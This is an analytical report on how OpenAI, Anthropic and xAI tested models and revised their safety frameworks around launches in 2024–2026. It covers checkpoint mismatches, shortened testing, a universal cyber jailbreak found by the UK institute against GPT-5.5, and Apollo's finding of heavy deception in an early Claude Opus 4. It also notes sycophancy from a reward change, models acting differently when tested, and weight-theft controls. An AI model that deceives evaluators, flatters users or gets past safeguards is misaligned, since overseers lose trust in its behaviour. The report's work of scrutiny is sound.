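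OpenAI gained little by not publishing a card for GPT-4.1, beyond avoiding awkward questions for a month, because the stronger o3 had stayed below every High threshold. It may have gained more from the lack of published tests for the Pro models, since a High result for o3-pro in biology or GPT-5.2 Pro in cybersecurity would have required stronger safeguards before release. No public evidence shows that either model would have crossed the threshold, partly because OpenAI chose not to publish tests.

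A wish to save time and money explains most of this without gaming. Pro versions are expensive to run, they share weights with a model that OpenAI had just tested, and OpenAI stated its proxy rule in the GPT-5 card. It also published the 81.67 per cent score, which it could have left out. The explanation is weakest for o3-pro. OpenAI's reason for testing GPT-5 Pro in biology applied equally to o3-pro two months earlier, when a bad result would have meant losing a rule-out.

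## Tests run on a version other than the one released, from o1 to GPT-5.5

Unlike the Pro versions, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5.5 differed in more than the amount of computation from what some testers had examined. The o1 model itself had changed by its release on 5 December 2024, while the more important change to GPT-5.5, released on 23 April 2026, was to the safeguards around the model.

### How a model changes after its tests

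A language model first learns to predict text in a long stage called pre-training. The developer then trains it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse dangerous requests. This second stage, post-training, usually takes much less computation, and developers can adjust it until shortly before launch. They also write a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before it receives a user's message, and connect the model to tools such as a web browser. Filters separate from the model may also block requests or answers. The product combines all of these parts, so a change to any of them can alter what it does.

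Even a small change to a model can alter its behavior. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it praised any idea they gave it. FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that adding a reward based on user feedback had weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

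Test scores from a version other than the one released may be too low or too high, depending on how the two differ. An early checkpoint that follows instructions or uses tools badly will score lower on a hacking test than the finished model, which makes it easier to rule out a dangerous level of capability. A checkpoint not yet trained to refuse may score higher because refusals don't hide what it can do, and evaluators often want such a version for that reason. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave the British and American government institutes one checkpoint representative of the launch model and another with reduced refusals.

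Safeguards need testing in their final form, because a filter that stopped an attack before an update may not stop it afterwards. Even tests of the final version may give misleading results if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently.

### o1 in December 2024

OpenAI published a system card with o1, its first full reasoning model, but had run the dangerous-capability tests on an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well than the released version. Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, noticed that by OpenAI's own figures o1 was in many ways worse than o1-preview, the trial version released that September. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company had not run some of the benchmarks on the release version, and that this version was better than the preview "in every meaningful way".

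In a version of the card posted later that month, OpenAI said it had tested two checkpoints. It used the 5 December release for its ordinary safety tests, such as whether the model refuses harmful requests. It used a "near-final" checkpoint for outside red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and for every test under its Preparedness Framework. Those tests covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act autonomously. OpenAI relied on them on the grounds that the underlying model had not changed and that the later training had mainly improved how it followed instructions and formats.

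Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the results OpenAI released alongside o1, and labelled as o1's, came from a substantially weaker model. Mowshowitz had first drafted a review that treated the scores as o1's, but had refused to believe several of them. The autonomy tests showed almost no progress over o1-preview, although users found o1 much better at programming. Mowshowitz asked OpenAI on 11 December which results applied to the released model and had received no substantive answer two days later. The criticism went too far in treating the refusal tests as out of date too, since OpenAI later said they used the release version.

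Roon blamed the pace of work, saying that progress was so fast that OpenAI had to write more cards. Roon also said that OpenAI meant the dangerous-capability tests to certify that a model was not dangerous, not to show off its abilities. The first point is believable. *Reminder AI safety is also a behavioral economics problem*, a post written the following week, argued that shaming developers would not work well and that researchers should make safety tests so painless that even sceptics would run them. The second point makes the choice of checkpoint harder to defend, because an understated score in a safety test could let a dangerous model through, whereas one in an advertisement loses the developer some sales.

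The outside testers also tested earlier versions. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government institutes, reported that the version they tested lacked some of the protections planned for release and had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. They rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. On 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45 per cent at least once in ten attempts, against 35 per cent for the best comparison model. On the British institute's own tasks for technical non-experts, it solved 79 per cent, against 90 per cent for the best comparison model. The institutes warned that a version better suited to tool use might do better on many of the tests, and they made no claims about other versions of o1.

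METR, which also tested an earlier checkpoint, found the same weakness. With specially adapted software, the model did about as well as people given two hours per task. But METR estimated that around 70 per cent of the failures it observed were probably spurious, including cases where the model misused its tools.

In a hypothetical case, a checkpoint succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts, the developer's threshold is 50, and 42 of the 60 failures are spurious. If later training removes the faults behind those failures and the model then succeeds in half of the 42 attempts, its score rises to 61. The finished model would be over the threshold without having learned anything new about the subject of the test.

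The error probably did not affect OpenAI's decision to release o1. OpenAI rated the model "medium" for persuasion and weapons of mass destruction and "low" for cybersecurity and autonomy, and its framework at the time allowed it to deploy any model rated medium or below once safeguards were in place. Mowshowitz thought the released o1 might deserve a medium rating in more areas but would have been surprised by a "high" one.

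OpenAI was clearer about its next reasoning model. Its *o3-mini System Card*, from January 2025, identifies a near-final checkpoint and the launched one, and lists which tests OpenAI ran on each. OpenAI used the near-final checkpoint only for red-teaming and two studies of persuasion with human participants, and ran all the other tests on the launched one. Less than two months after o1, it was therefore able to run most of its tests on the version that customers would get.

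### The report on shortened testing

In April 2025 Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days for tests that had once taken months. The article, reproduced by Bernie Goldbach in *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (2025), cited eight people familiar with the company's testing. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. Two years earlier, testers had six months with GPT-4. One of them said some of its dangerous capabilities were found only after two months of testing.

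OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the work, and that it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. Automation is a fair answer for existing tests, which a company can quickly rerun on each new model, but it does less to help find dangers that nobody has yet written a test for.

OpenAI had also been short of testing time in 2024. After GPT-4o's one-week tests, a member of the company's preparedness team said the approach was "just not the best way to do it" and that the company was rethinking its methods, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly squeezed through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni in just one week*.

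The Financial Times also reported the complaint about checkpoints, quoting a former member of OpenAI's technical staff who called it "bad practice" to release a model different from the one evaluated. OpenAI said the checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it launched. That description fits o3-mini, for which OpenAI described small changes, better than it fits o1. An OpenAI employee had publicly recommended the released version of o1 as better than the one tested.

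If the launch date is fixed, addressing complaints about short tests makes it harder to address complaints about early checkpoints. A developer can give testers the final model for a few days or an earlier one for several weeks. Giving them the final model for several weeks means launching later, and the article's sources said that competition was pushing OpenAI to launch sooner.

OpenAI had also promised to build customised models, not meant for release, and train them further on specialised material such as virology to see how much help a determined misuser could extract. The report found that it had done so only in a limited way, with an older and less capable model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies the model as GPT-4o. OpenAI mentioned that model's result on one biological task in the o3-mini card but gave no comparable result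 for any newer model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the company was not following through, the public deserved to know. OpenAI answered that there was no agreed method for such training, and that it was confident in its own methods and described them openly in its reports.

### GPT-5.5 and the safeguards nobody outside could verify

By April 2026 OpenAI was much more open about which version each outside group had tested.

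| Tester | Subject | Version tested |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biology | Two pre-release checkpoints, slightly different from the released model |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Biology and cyber | A representative launch checkpoint and one with reduced refusals |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber abilities | A representative launch checkpoint and one with reduced refusals |
| Irregular | Cyber abilities | Not stated |
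| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | A representative checkpoint of the final model |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber safeguards | A configuration that OpenAI later changed |

SecureBio finished its work two weeks before the launch and planned to repeat the tests on the deployed model and report any differences as needed. This is a sensible way to handle a small gap between versions, but repeating them after launch can lead only to a correction.

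The safeguards were a bigger problem. The British institute found a universal jailbreak, one method that gets past a model's protections on many requests. It drew forbidden answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, including in longer exchanges where the model acted as an agent. Experts took six hours to develop it. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but the version it gave the institute had a configuration fault, so the institute could not verify that the final configuration worked.

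OpenAI had commissioned separate red-teaming campaigns, and it reported that the final launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks "from these campaigns". That report does not cover the institute's jailbreak, which came from a different exercise. OpenAI may have tested that jailbreak against the new safeguards too, but it published no result.

The release depended heavily on this evidence because GPT-5.5 was so capable. In one of ten attempts, it completed the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judged from an internal version of the safeguards report that the safeguards were sufficient for a model rated High in cybersecurity.

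Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. Hashim accepted that the new safeguards might be robust and that other protections remained. OpenAI monitors accounts and can ban them, so someone who got past the filters might not keep access for long. The six hours of expert work also provide some protection, but only until someone shares the method.

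### An early warning and a leaderboard entry

Testing an early checkpoint can be very useful, as it was with Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found so much deception in an early version that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even for use inside the company. Anthropic published this advice in its May 2025 system card. Anthropic had also found that early versions were too willing to obey harmful system prompts, and discovered that it had accidentally left out training data meant to prevent this. It said further training largely fixed the problem.

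Testing early gave Anthropic time to act on a bad result. Anthropic also published an unflattering finding that it could have left out, which is evidence against gaming. But its assurance that the released model was better was based mainly on its own tests, much like OpenAI's assurance about GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a public leaderboard on which visitors compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It ranked second. Meta disclosed in the small print of its launch announcement that it had tuned this version for conversation. Developers could download only the ordinary version, which later ranked 32nd. A news article reposted in GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) says Meta admitted to promoting scores from a version different from the one it gave developers. LMArena said Meta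 should have made it clearer that the model was customised.

No safety approval depended on the leaderboard, so the episode is only indirect evidence about system cards. It does show that a developer may prepare a special version when a high score is worth having. In a dangerous-capability test the developer benefits from a low score, so the equivalent would be to submit an unusually clumsy or cautious version. The o1 checkpoint was clumsy, but nothing public suggests that OpenAI chose it for that reason.

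Developers can also publish a best-case score openly. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement included the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", and Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that the models most ChatGPT users get may differ slightly from those that produced the scores. A customer should discount such a figure, but a regulator would want one for dangerous abilities, because it shows what the model can do under the best conditions the developer could arrange.

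### When an early test can stand in for a final one

An early result can support a release if the margin is large enough. In the invented example of Heron, the trainees solved 31 of 50 puzzles. If an early checkpoint of Heron solved 6, and post-training had never added more than 5 to the score of the developer's earlier models, the developer could reasonably expect the finished model to score well below the trainees. If the checkpoint solved 28, the developer would need to run the puzzles again on the finished model. A safeguard that has already failed has no such margin, so the developer has to repeat the attack on the repaired version and then look for new attacks.

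Neither release clearly broke OpenAI's rules. At the time of o1, its framework allowed some use of earlier results, calling for testing as often as needed to catch any "non-trivial capability change". OpenAI judged that the last round of training had not produced such a change. That is hard to reconcile with the advice to ignore the published scores because the released model was better, though a model can become more pleasant to use without becoming more dangerous. For GPT-5.5, the framework required adequate safeguards but let OpenAI decide whether they were adequate, and OpenAI had not committed to waiting for the institute.

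OpenAI gained little except time from testing a different checkpoint of o1, because the ratings would have had to rise a long way to prevent the launch. It stood to gain more by launching GPT-5.5 without a repeat test of the repaired safeguards. The test would have caused a delay, and if the institute had broken the safeguards again, OpenAI would have found it much harder to justify a High-rated launch on 23 April.

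Haste explains why OpenAI used an old checkpoint for o1, but it is a less convincing explanation for the labelling, because naming the checkpoint would have taken only a sentence. For GPT-5.5, a configuration fault is an ordinary reason for a failed check, and OpenAI is unlikely to have disclosed the jailbreak and the missing verification in its own card if it were trying to hide a weakness. But the fault does not explain why OpenAI released the model before the institute could try again. OpenAI gave no dates for the safeguard test, so outsiders cannot tell whether a second attempt would have delayed the launch by a day or several weeks.

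## Rules revised days before launch: OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025

OpenAI issued a new version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic amended its equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 14 May, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. Both companies published their changes, but the timing raised the question of whether the new models could have met the old rules.

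### What OpenAI changed

Under the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It rated the model with and without safeguards, and could release it only if the rating with safeguards was Medium or lower. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept only the High and Critical levels and reduced the categories to three: cybersecurity, AI self-improvement, and biological and chemical threats.

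| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for release | Medium or lower with safeguards in place | Below High, or High with sufficient safeguards |
| Persuasion | A tracked category | Outside the framework |
| Versions to test | Include versions fine-tuned for a particular misuse | A version that rarely refuses, with fine-tuning if attackers could do it too |
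| Outside checks | Independent audits of the test results | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks a launch warrants them and they are feasible |
| A rival releases a dangerous system | No provision | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on conditions |

OpenAI said it dropped Low and Medium because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. That is an odd description, since Medium had been the highest rating a model could have and still be released, and OpenAI had rated o3-mini Medium overall only that January. Removing the lower labels did not let a more dangerous model through, because neither version of the framework held up a release unless the model reached High. But outsiders can no longer see a model move from Low to Medium, which used to show them that it was becoming more dangerous well before any restriction applied.

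One of OpenAI's changes improved how it checks whether safeguards work. It used to run the same capability tests on the protected model and see whether its rating fell. But a model trained to refuse the test questions would score badly even if a simple jailbreak could get the answers out of it. OpenAI called this approach "flawed" and replaced it with a separate assessment of each safeguard.

The removal of persuasion from the tracked risks was more contentious. The old framework rated a model High if it could persuade people as well as "a country-wide change agent", and Critical if it could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest. The new framework tracks only risks that meet five criteria. One is that the harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion did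 not qualify. It would instead rely on investigations of misuse and its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, accepted that society has to deal with some of the problem, but argued that society could not cope with a model at the old Critical level. It also objected that a preparedness framework is supposed to track risks long before they become problems.

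The change to OpenAI's policy on fine-tuning, or further training on specialised material, attracted less notice. OpenAI had promised to test models fine-tuned to show the worst case for each kind of misuse. The new framework calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, run with the best available supporting software. It mentions fine-tuning for cases where attackers could fine-tune the model themselves, for example if OpenAI released the weights.

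One reasonable argument for the narrower promise is that ordinary ChatGPT users cannot retrain the model, so testing a retrained version may overstate what they could do with it. But such a test also shows how dangerous the model would be if someone stole its weights, and it gives earlier warning of what the next model may do unaided. In its change log, OpenAI describes the revision as providing "more detail" on its methods and does not mention that it had narrowed the promise. The new wording was closer to the limited testing that the Financial Times had reported earlier that month.

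OpenAI added in a footnote that a model it fine-tunes from one rated below High will ordinarily need no further safety measures unless it has reason to believe the model's capabilities have increased significantly. OpenAI also made the testing rule stricter in one respect, saying it would test with the "highest-capability tier of system settings". Two months later, it released o3-pro without publishing separate tests of it.

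### The rival-release clause

The new framework also allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

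The reasoning is that once a dangerous system is freely available elsewhere, strict safeguards on a second one prevent less harm. But the conditions become easier to meet as the rival becomes more reckless. If the rival had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could have very few and still be more protective, and it could argue that its model added little to the danger.

A rival's conduct could also influence OpenAI's decision without OpenAI formally using the adjustment clause or announcing anything publicly. In a separate passage on whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI tells its Safety Advisory Group to consider the risk already created by other companies' deployments, and that passage does not require a public announcement.

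Anthropic already had a similar provision in version 2.1 of its policy. It said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and make the case to the US government for regulation. It could lower its safeguards before a rival had released anything, and it did not promise to keep them stronger than the rival's.

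The clause did not help o3, because OpenAI judged the model to be below High and so needed no High safeguards to lower.

### Could o3 have launched under the old framework?

OpenAI probably could have released o3 under its old rules. The best evidence is Deep Research, the report-writing tool that OpenAI launched under those rules in February 2025. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), an early version of o3 powered the tool. The old rules allowed its release only if OpenAI rated it Medium or lower with safeguards. The released o3 was a later version, though, and might have been more capable.

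The results for o3 itself support the same conclusion. In its card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) concluded that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which closely matches the old definition of Medium. A model could reach the old High level either by enabling people with basic training to create a threat or by enabling an expert to develop a new one. OpenAI thought its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. None of the four biology tests in the card directly measured whether o3 could help an expert develop a new threat, and the new framework had removed that criterion for High.

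In cybersecurity, one way a model could reach the old High level was by carrying out a whole attack after receiving a detailed strategy. o3 failed both of OpenAI's simulated network exercises when it had only a rough plan, but did well when it also had part of the code. Code is more help than a strategy, and the old definition concerned well-defended targets, so o3 was probably below High in cybersecurity too.

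Under the old autonomy category, a High rating required a model to do open-ended, novel machine-learning work on a company's own production code. OpenAI described o3 as competent at "well-specified coding tasks", a phrase from the old definition of Medium. METR estimated that o3 could complete tasks lasting about an hour and a half with 50 per cent reliability. OpenAI gave o3 no rating for persuasion. It had rated o1 and o3-mini Medium, meaning they were about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece. To match a national political figure, o3 would have had to be far more persuasive than those models.

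It is less clear whether OpenAI ran the tests on o3 that the old framework called for. OpenAI wrote that it had used custom post-training where relevant, and gave the example of a "helpful-only" model, trained to answer even unsafe requests. It reported no results from a version specially trained in biology. Such a version could have mattered because o3 was already near the threshold. In a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the helpful-only version with web access beat the median expert score of 42 per cent, but not the experts' consensus score of 54 per cent.

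Even a High result probably would not have kept o3 off the market. The old framework allowed OpenAI to release the model if safeguards brought the rating back to Medium, and in one biology test the launch versions consistently refused every question about operational planning. OpenAI would also have had to strengthen its protection of the weights, so the old rules might have required more time and money.

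### Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard

Anthropic's policy groups its protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2, the baseline for all its models until May 2025, includes security that should stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 has a deployment standard, which addresses misuse by customers, and a security standard, which addresses theft of the model's weights. A thief with the weights could run the model on other computers without Anthropic's filters and monitoring.

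A model needs ASL-3 security if it can significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if it can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If the company cannot show that a model is far enough below a threshold, it must act as though the model has crossed it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold, so it applied ASL-3 as a precaution while it continued to study the question.

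The security standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic must consider attackers including organised criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees, and state programmes that attack many targets with known techniques, but it does not have to stop a state that targets it specifically. It must map the likely attacks, control and monitor access to the weights, and plan independent audits. It expects to need 5 to 10 per cent of its staff working on security.

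By launch day, Anthropic had introduced more than 100 new controls and had 5.2 per cent of its staff in security roles. Employees who needed access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expired automatically. Anthropic had also begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. The files are so large that a low limit makes theft slow enough to notice. At one megabyte a second, for example, copying one terabyte would take nearly 12 days. Anthropic described this control as preliminary and expected to make it effective over time.

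### The old and new footnotes

The amendment of 14 May changed a footnote about employees.

| | Version 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Version 2.2, 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that Anthropic must reduce | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Insiders it need not stop | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Who is a "basic" insider | Term not used | Someone without lasting or temporary access to systems that process model weights |
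| Who is a "sophisticated" insider | Not defined | Someone who has lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access |

The old wording let Anthropic disregard an insider only if that person was both highly sophisticated and working for a state, while the new wording required only one of the two. The new definition of "sophisticated" also doesn't depend on skill. An engineer who can request access to the weights counts as sophisticated even if unskilled at theft, while an expert hacker in the accounts department counts as basic. The people best placed to steal the weights were therefore outside the standard, although its main text still listed "internal employees" among the attackers it covered.

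### Had Anthropic already broken its policy?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued the day after the launch that Anthropic might have been violating its own policy before it changed the footnote. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model needed it. If the protections were not ready, the company had to adopt temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic's protections met the new standard but not the old one, because otherwise it would have had little reason to amend the footnote. If so, it might have broken its policy from the day it could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3 until 14 May.

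Greenblatt also listed ways Anthropic could have stayed compliant. It might have used temporary measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep, or temporarily deleted any copies of the weights outside secure storage until the change took effect. A late security review that went beyond what the standard required might have revealed a gap, which Anthropic then covered temporarily. Anthropic could also, technically, have made its decision about Opus 4 after 14 May. Greenblatt hoped this was not the explanation, because it would leave only eight days between the decision and the release, and because deliberately delaying the tests until the rule had changed would be especially bad.

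The policy allowed Anthropic to comply through temporary measures, such as keeping the weights in an isolated network built for that purpose. If no such measure was adequate, Anthropic had to delete the weights. It had also promised not to train any model of similar or greater capability until ASL-3 security was in place, a commitment it removed in 2026. Failing the old standard could therefore have disrupted research as well as the launch.

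Anthropic's preparations fit either account. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, the company decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not established that they were necessary. This makes it more likely that substantial protections were ready in time. But Anthropic also had months to notice that the footnote required too much, and it did not change the footnote's wording when it revised the policy on 31 March.

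Anthropic's procedures should have produced documents that show whether it breached its policy. Its leaders had to receive separate reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards. They also had to send any plan for temporary measures to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. A plan dated before 14 May that met the old standard would support Anthropic. A finding before that date that ASL-3 could not be ruled out, combined with inadequate insider protections and no such plan, would show a breach. Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 protections gave no date for the decision on Opus 4.

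### Was the change minor?

Anthropic (2026) calls the amendment "a minor revision" in its history of the policy. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) gives the reasons. The weapons threshold concerns many people getting an unprotected model, which Anthropic thought more likely through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights, so they did not affect the risk much. For the threshold on automated research, the main danger was that the model might sabotage work inside the company, which does not depend on theft.

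Greenblatt disagreed with both arguments. Thieves might take the weights for their commercial value, and the weights might then spread to people who wanted weapons. A less careful developer could use a stolen automated researcher to speed up its own work. ASL-3 security also has to be adequate for every model up to the next threshold, including ones much more capable than Opus 4.

Anthropic's argument about the research threshold is also hard to reconcile with the rest of its policy. If the danger there generally does not involve theft, it is unclear why reaching the threshold triggers a standard for preventing theft. The argument about weapons is stronger, since a jailbreak anyone can copy would reach more people than a secret theft. But in its report on the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic warned that stolen weights would give attackers the "persistent and unfettered access" central to its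 concerns.

The size of the change depends on how many people could request access to the weights, which Anthropic did not disclose. In a company of 1,000, the standard would still cover almost everyone if 30 people could request access, but it would exclude half the staff, probably including most of the engineers, if 500 could. Greenblatt guessed that the proportion could be high because the phrase "systems that process model weights" might include any way of working with the weights except through a tightly restricted interface.

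Excluding those employees might also weaken protection against outsiders. Criminals often break into an organisation by taking over an employee's account, so if a single employee could steal from a system, a criminal with that employee's password may be able to as well. Requiring a second person's approval guards against this. Anthropic had described plans for such a control in October 2024, which suggests that its actual defences went further than the amended footnote required. The report on the protections did not state whether they would have met the old version, but it listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work still to do.

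### The missing ASL-4 definition

A second dispute concerned a promise that Anthropic had already dropped. In 2023 it promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, this meant that before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would set the capability thresholds for the next level and the tests that would give warning of them. When Opus 4 came out, the policy included higher capability thresholds but no such tests. Anthropic said it would explain in a future update the ASL-4 protections for the higher weapons threshold, which concerns help to state programmes.

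An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 rewrite. The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, saying that the board has to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. After publication, the company added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4.

Anthropic had recorded the withdrawal 52 days before the launch, in the change log for version 2.1. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not naturally come in matching levels, so it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. This reason is sensible, since a model might become dangerous in biology long before it could automate research. But the summary on Anthropic's website mentioned only the new commitment, not the one it replaced.

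The missing definition made it harder to check Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. Outsiders could read the thresholds, but they could not compare the results with warning tests that Anthropic had set in advance or see what protections would have been needed if the model had failed.

### Which revision lowered a bar the new model had to clear?

Anthropic's amendment made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet, at least on paper, when the company was treating Opus 4 as a model that needed it. It is unclear whether Anthropic would have failed the old version. OpenAI removed persuasion as a category and narrowed a testing promise, but o3 would probably have had an acceptable rating under the old framework. To settle whether it would have, OpenAI would have to publish persuasion results for o3 and results for a version trained specially in biology, if it ran those tests. Its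 old rules also required staff who proposed a change to the framework to summarise the evidence for and against it, and that summary might show whether anyone had discussed o3.

Both companies published their new rules and gave reasons, as the Seoul commitments required. Anthropic gave eight days' notice and published a marked-up copy showing the changes, which helped critics object. Its launch-day report reproduced the new footnote without mentioning that the wording was eight days old. OpenAI gave one day's notice and stated in the o3 card that this was the first launch under the new framework. It explained its decision on persuasion in detail but did not mention in its change log that it had dropped the promise of independent audits.

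The revision gave OpenAI some freedom, since a High rating for persuasion could no longer delay o3 and the company no longer had to build a specialised version of the model for every kind of misuse. Anthropic may have gained more. If its protections fell short of the old standard, the amendment spared it from choosing between costly temporary measures and restrictions on both the launch and further training.

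An innocent explanation is fairly convincing for OpenAI, which rewrote the whole framework, added duties as well as removing them, and had an obvious reason to finish before its next major launch. It is weaker for Anthropic, which changed one footnote, six weeks after its previous revision, on a standard it was about to apply for the first time. Staff may have discovered while preparing their report that "most insider risk" was too vague or committed the company to more protection than the threat justified. That would be an honest reason for the change, but it does not explain why Anthropic could not apply the old standard to Opus 4 and amend it afterwards.

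The strongest evidence that Anthropic was not gaming the approval is that it applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. It could have argued instead that the model fell below the relevant capability threshold, as OpenAI did for o3. Greenblatt thought that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to need ASL-3 protections, and that their developers had much weaker safeguards.

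## Grok 4 and safeguard claims that outsiders could not check

Anthropic described its protections for Claude Opus 4 in a detailed report on launch day. Elon Musk's xAI also began relying on safeguards that summer, because its model Grok 4 outscored human experts on tests of practical biology. But xAI didn't describe those safeguards until six weeks after the release, in a seven-page card with little that outsiders could check.

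### From a draft framework to a card

xAI wrote its draft safety framework, *RMF Draft* (2025), to meet the deadline in the Seoul commitments. The draft, dated 10 February 2025, left the most important numbers blank. For the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in a virology laboratory, it gave the threshold as "X%", with 15 per cent as an example. xAI intended to set the real figures in a later version and to give Grok adequate safeguards before making it generally available.

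Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website about developers' safety practices, notes in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025) that xAI had planned to update the draft within three months. xAI had not published a final version by the end of May.

Musk launched Grok 4 on 9 July without a system card or a finished safety framework. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reported that the hour-long demonstration never mentioned the previous day's scandal, in which the Grok chatbot made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".

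Researchers at rival companies objected within days. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the missing documentation "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. Boaz Barak of OpenAI compared Grok unfavourably with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model known for weak protections. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quotes him as saying that even R1 "at least sometimes requires jailbreak". Both critics worked for competitors, and OpenAI had also published cards late, but any developer should answer Marks's questions in its system card.

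Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. xAI did not respond when Fortune asked whether a card existed (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). xAI published the card and the final framework on 20 August, 42 days after the launch.

### The card as a safety case

xAI's main claim in the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is that, with its safeguards, Grok 4 "presents a low risk for malicious use and loss of control". The table lists the claims that support it. The last one comes from the new *Risk Management Framework* (2025), where xAI described its security.

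| Claim | Evidence xAI gave | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 refuses almost all harmful requests | It answered 0 to 1 per cent of a set of thousands, with or without jailbreaks | A sample of the requests and jailbreaks, and the error rate of the model that graded the answers |
| It resists misuse when acting as an agent | It complied with 14 per cent of harmful tasks, and 2 per cent of attempts to hijack it succeeded | Access to the model, since both tests are public |
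| Filters block help with biological and chemical weapons | None | The share of forbidden requests that get through, including disguised ones |
| Instructions to be honest sharply reduce deception | A 43 per cent dishonesty rate with the instructions | The rate without them |
| It is worse at complete cyberattacks than a human professional | Unnamed "third-party testing" | The tester's name, the tasks and the scores |
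| The company's security would stop a motivated thief not working for a state | None | An auditor's opinion, or a summary of test break-ins |

The filters matter most because xAI's case on biological weapons depended on stopping people from using Grok 4's knowledge, which the company accepted was dangerous. Through the API, the model scored 60 per cent on the text questions in the virology test, where human experts average 22.1 per cent. The framework set a suitable limit, requiring Grok to answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions on a biology and chemistry test that xAI had built with SecureBio, but xAI did not report Grok 4's result. The refusal score is a poor substitute, because it covers all kinds of crime and the requests showed "clear intent" to do harm, which makes them easier to recognise.

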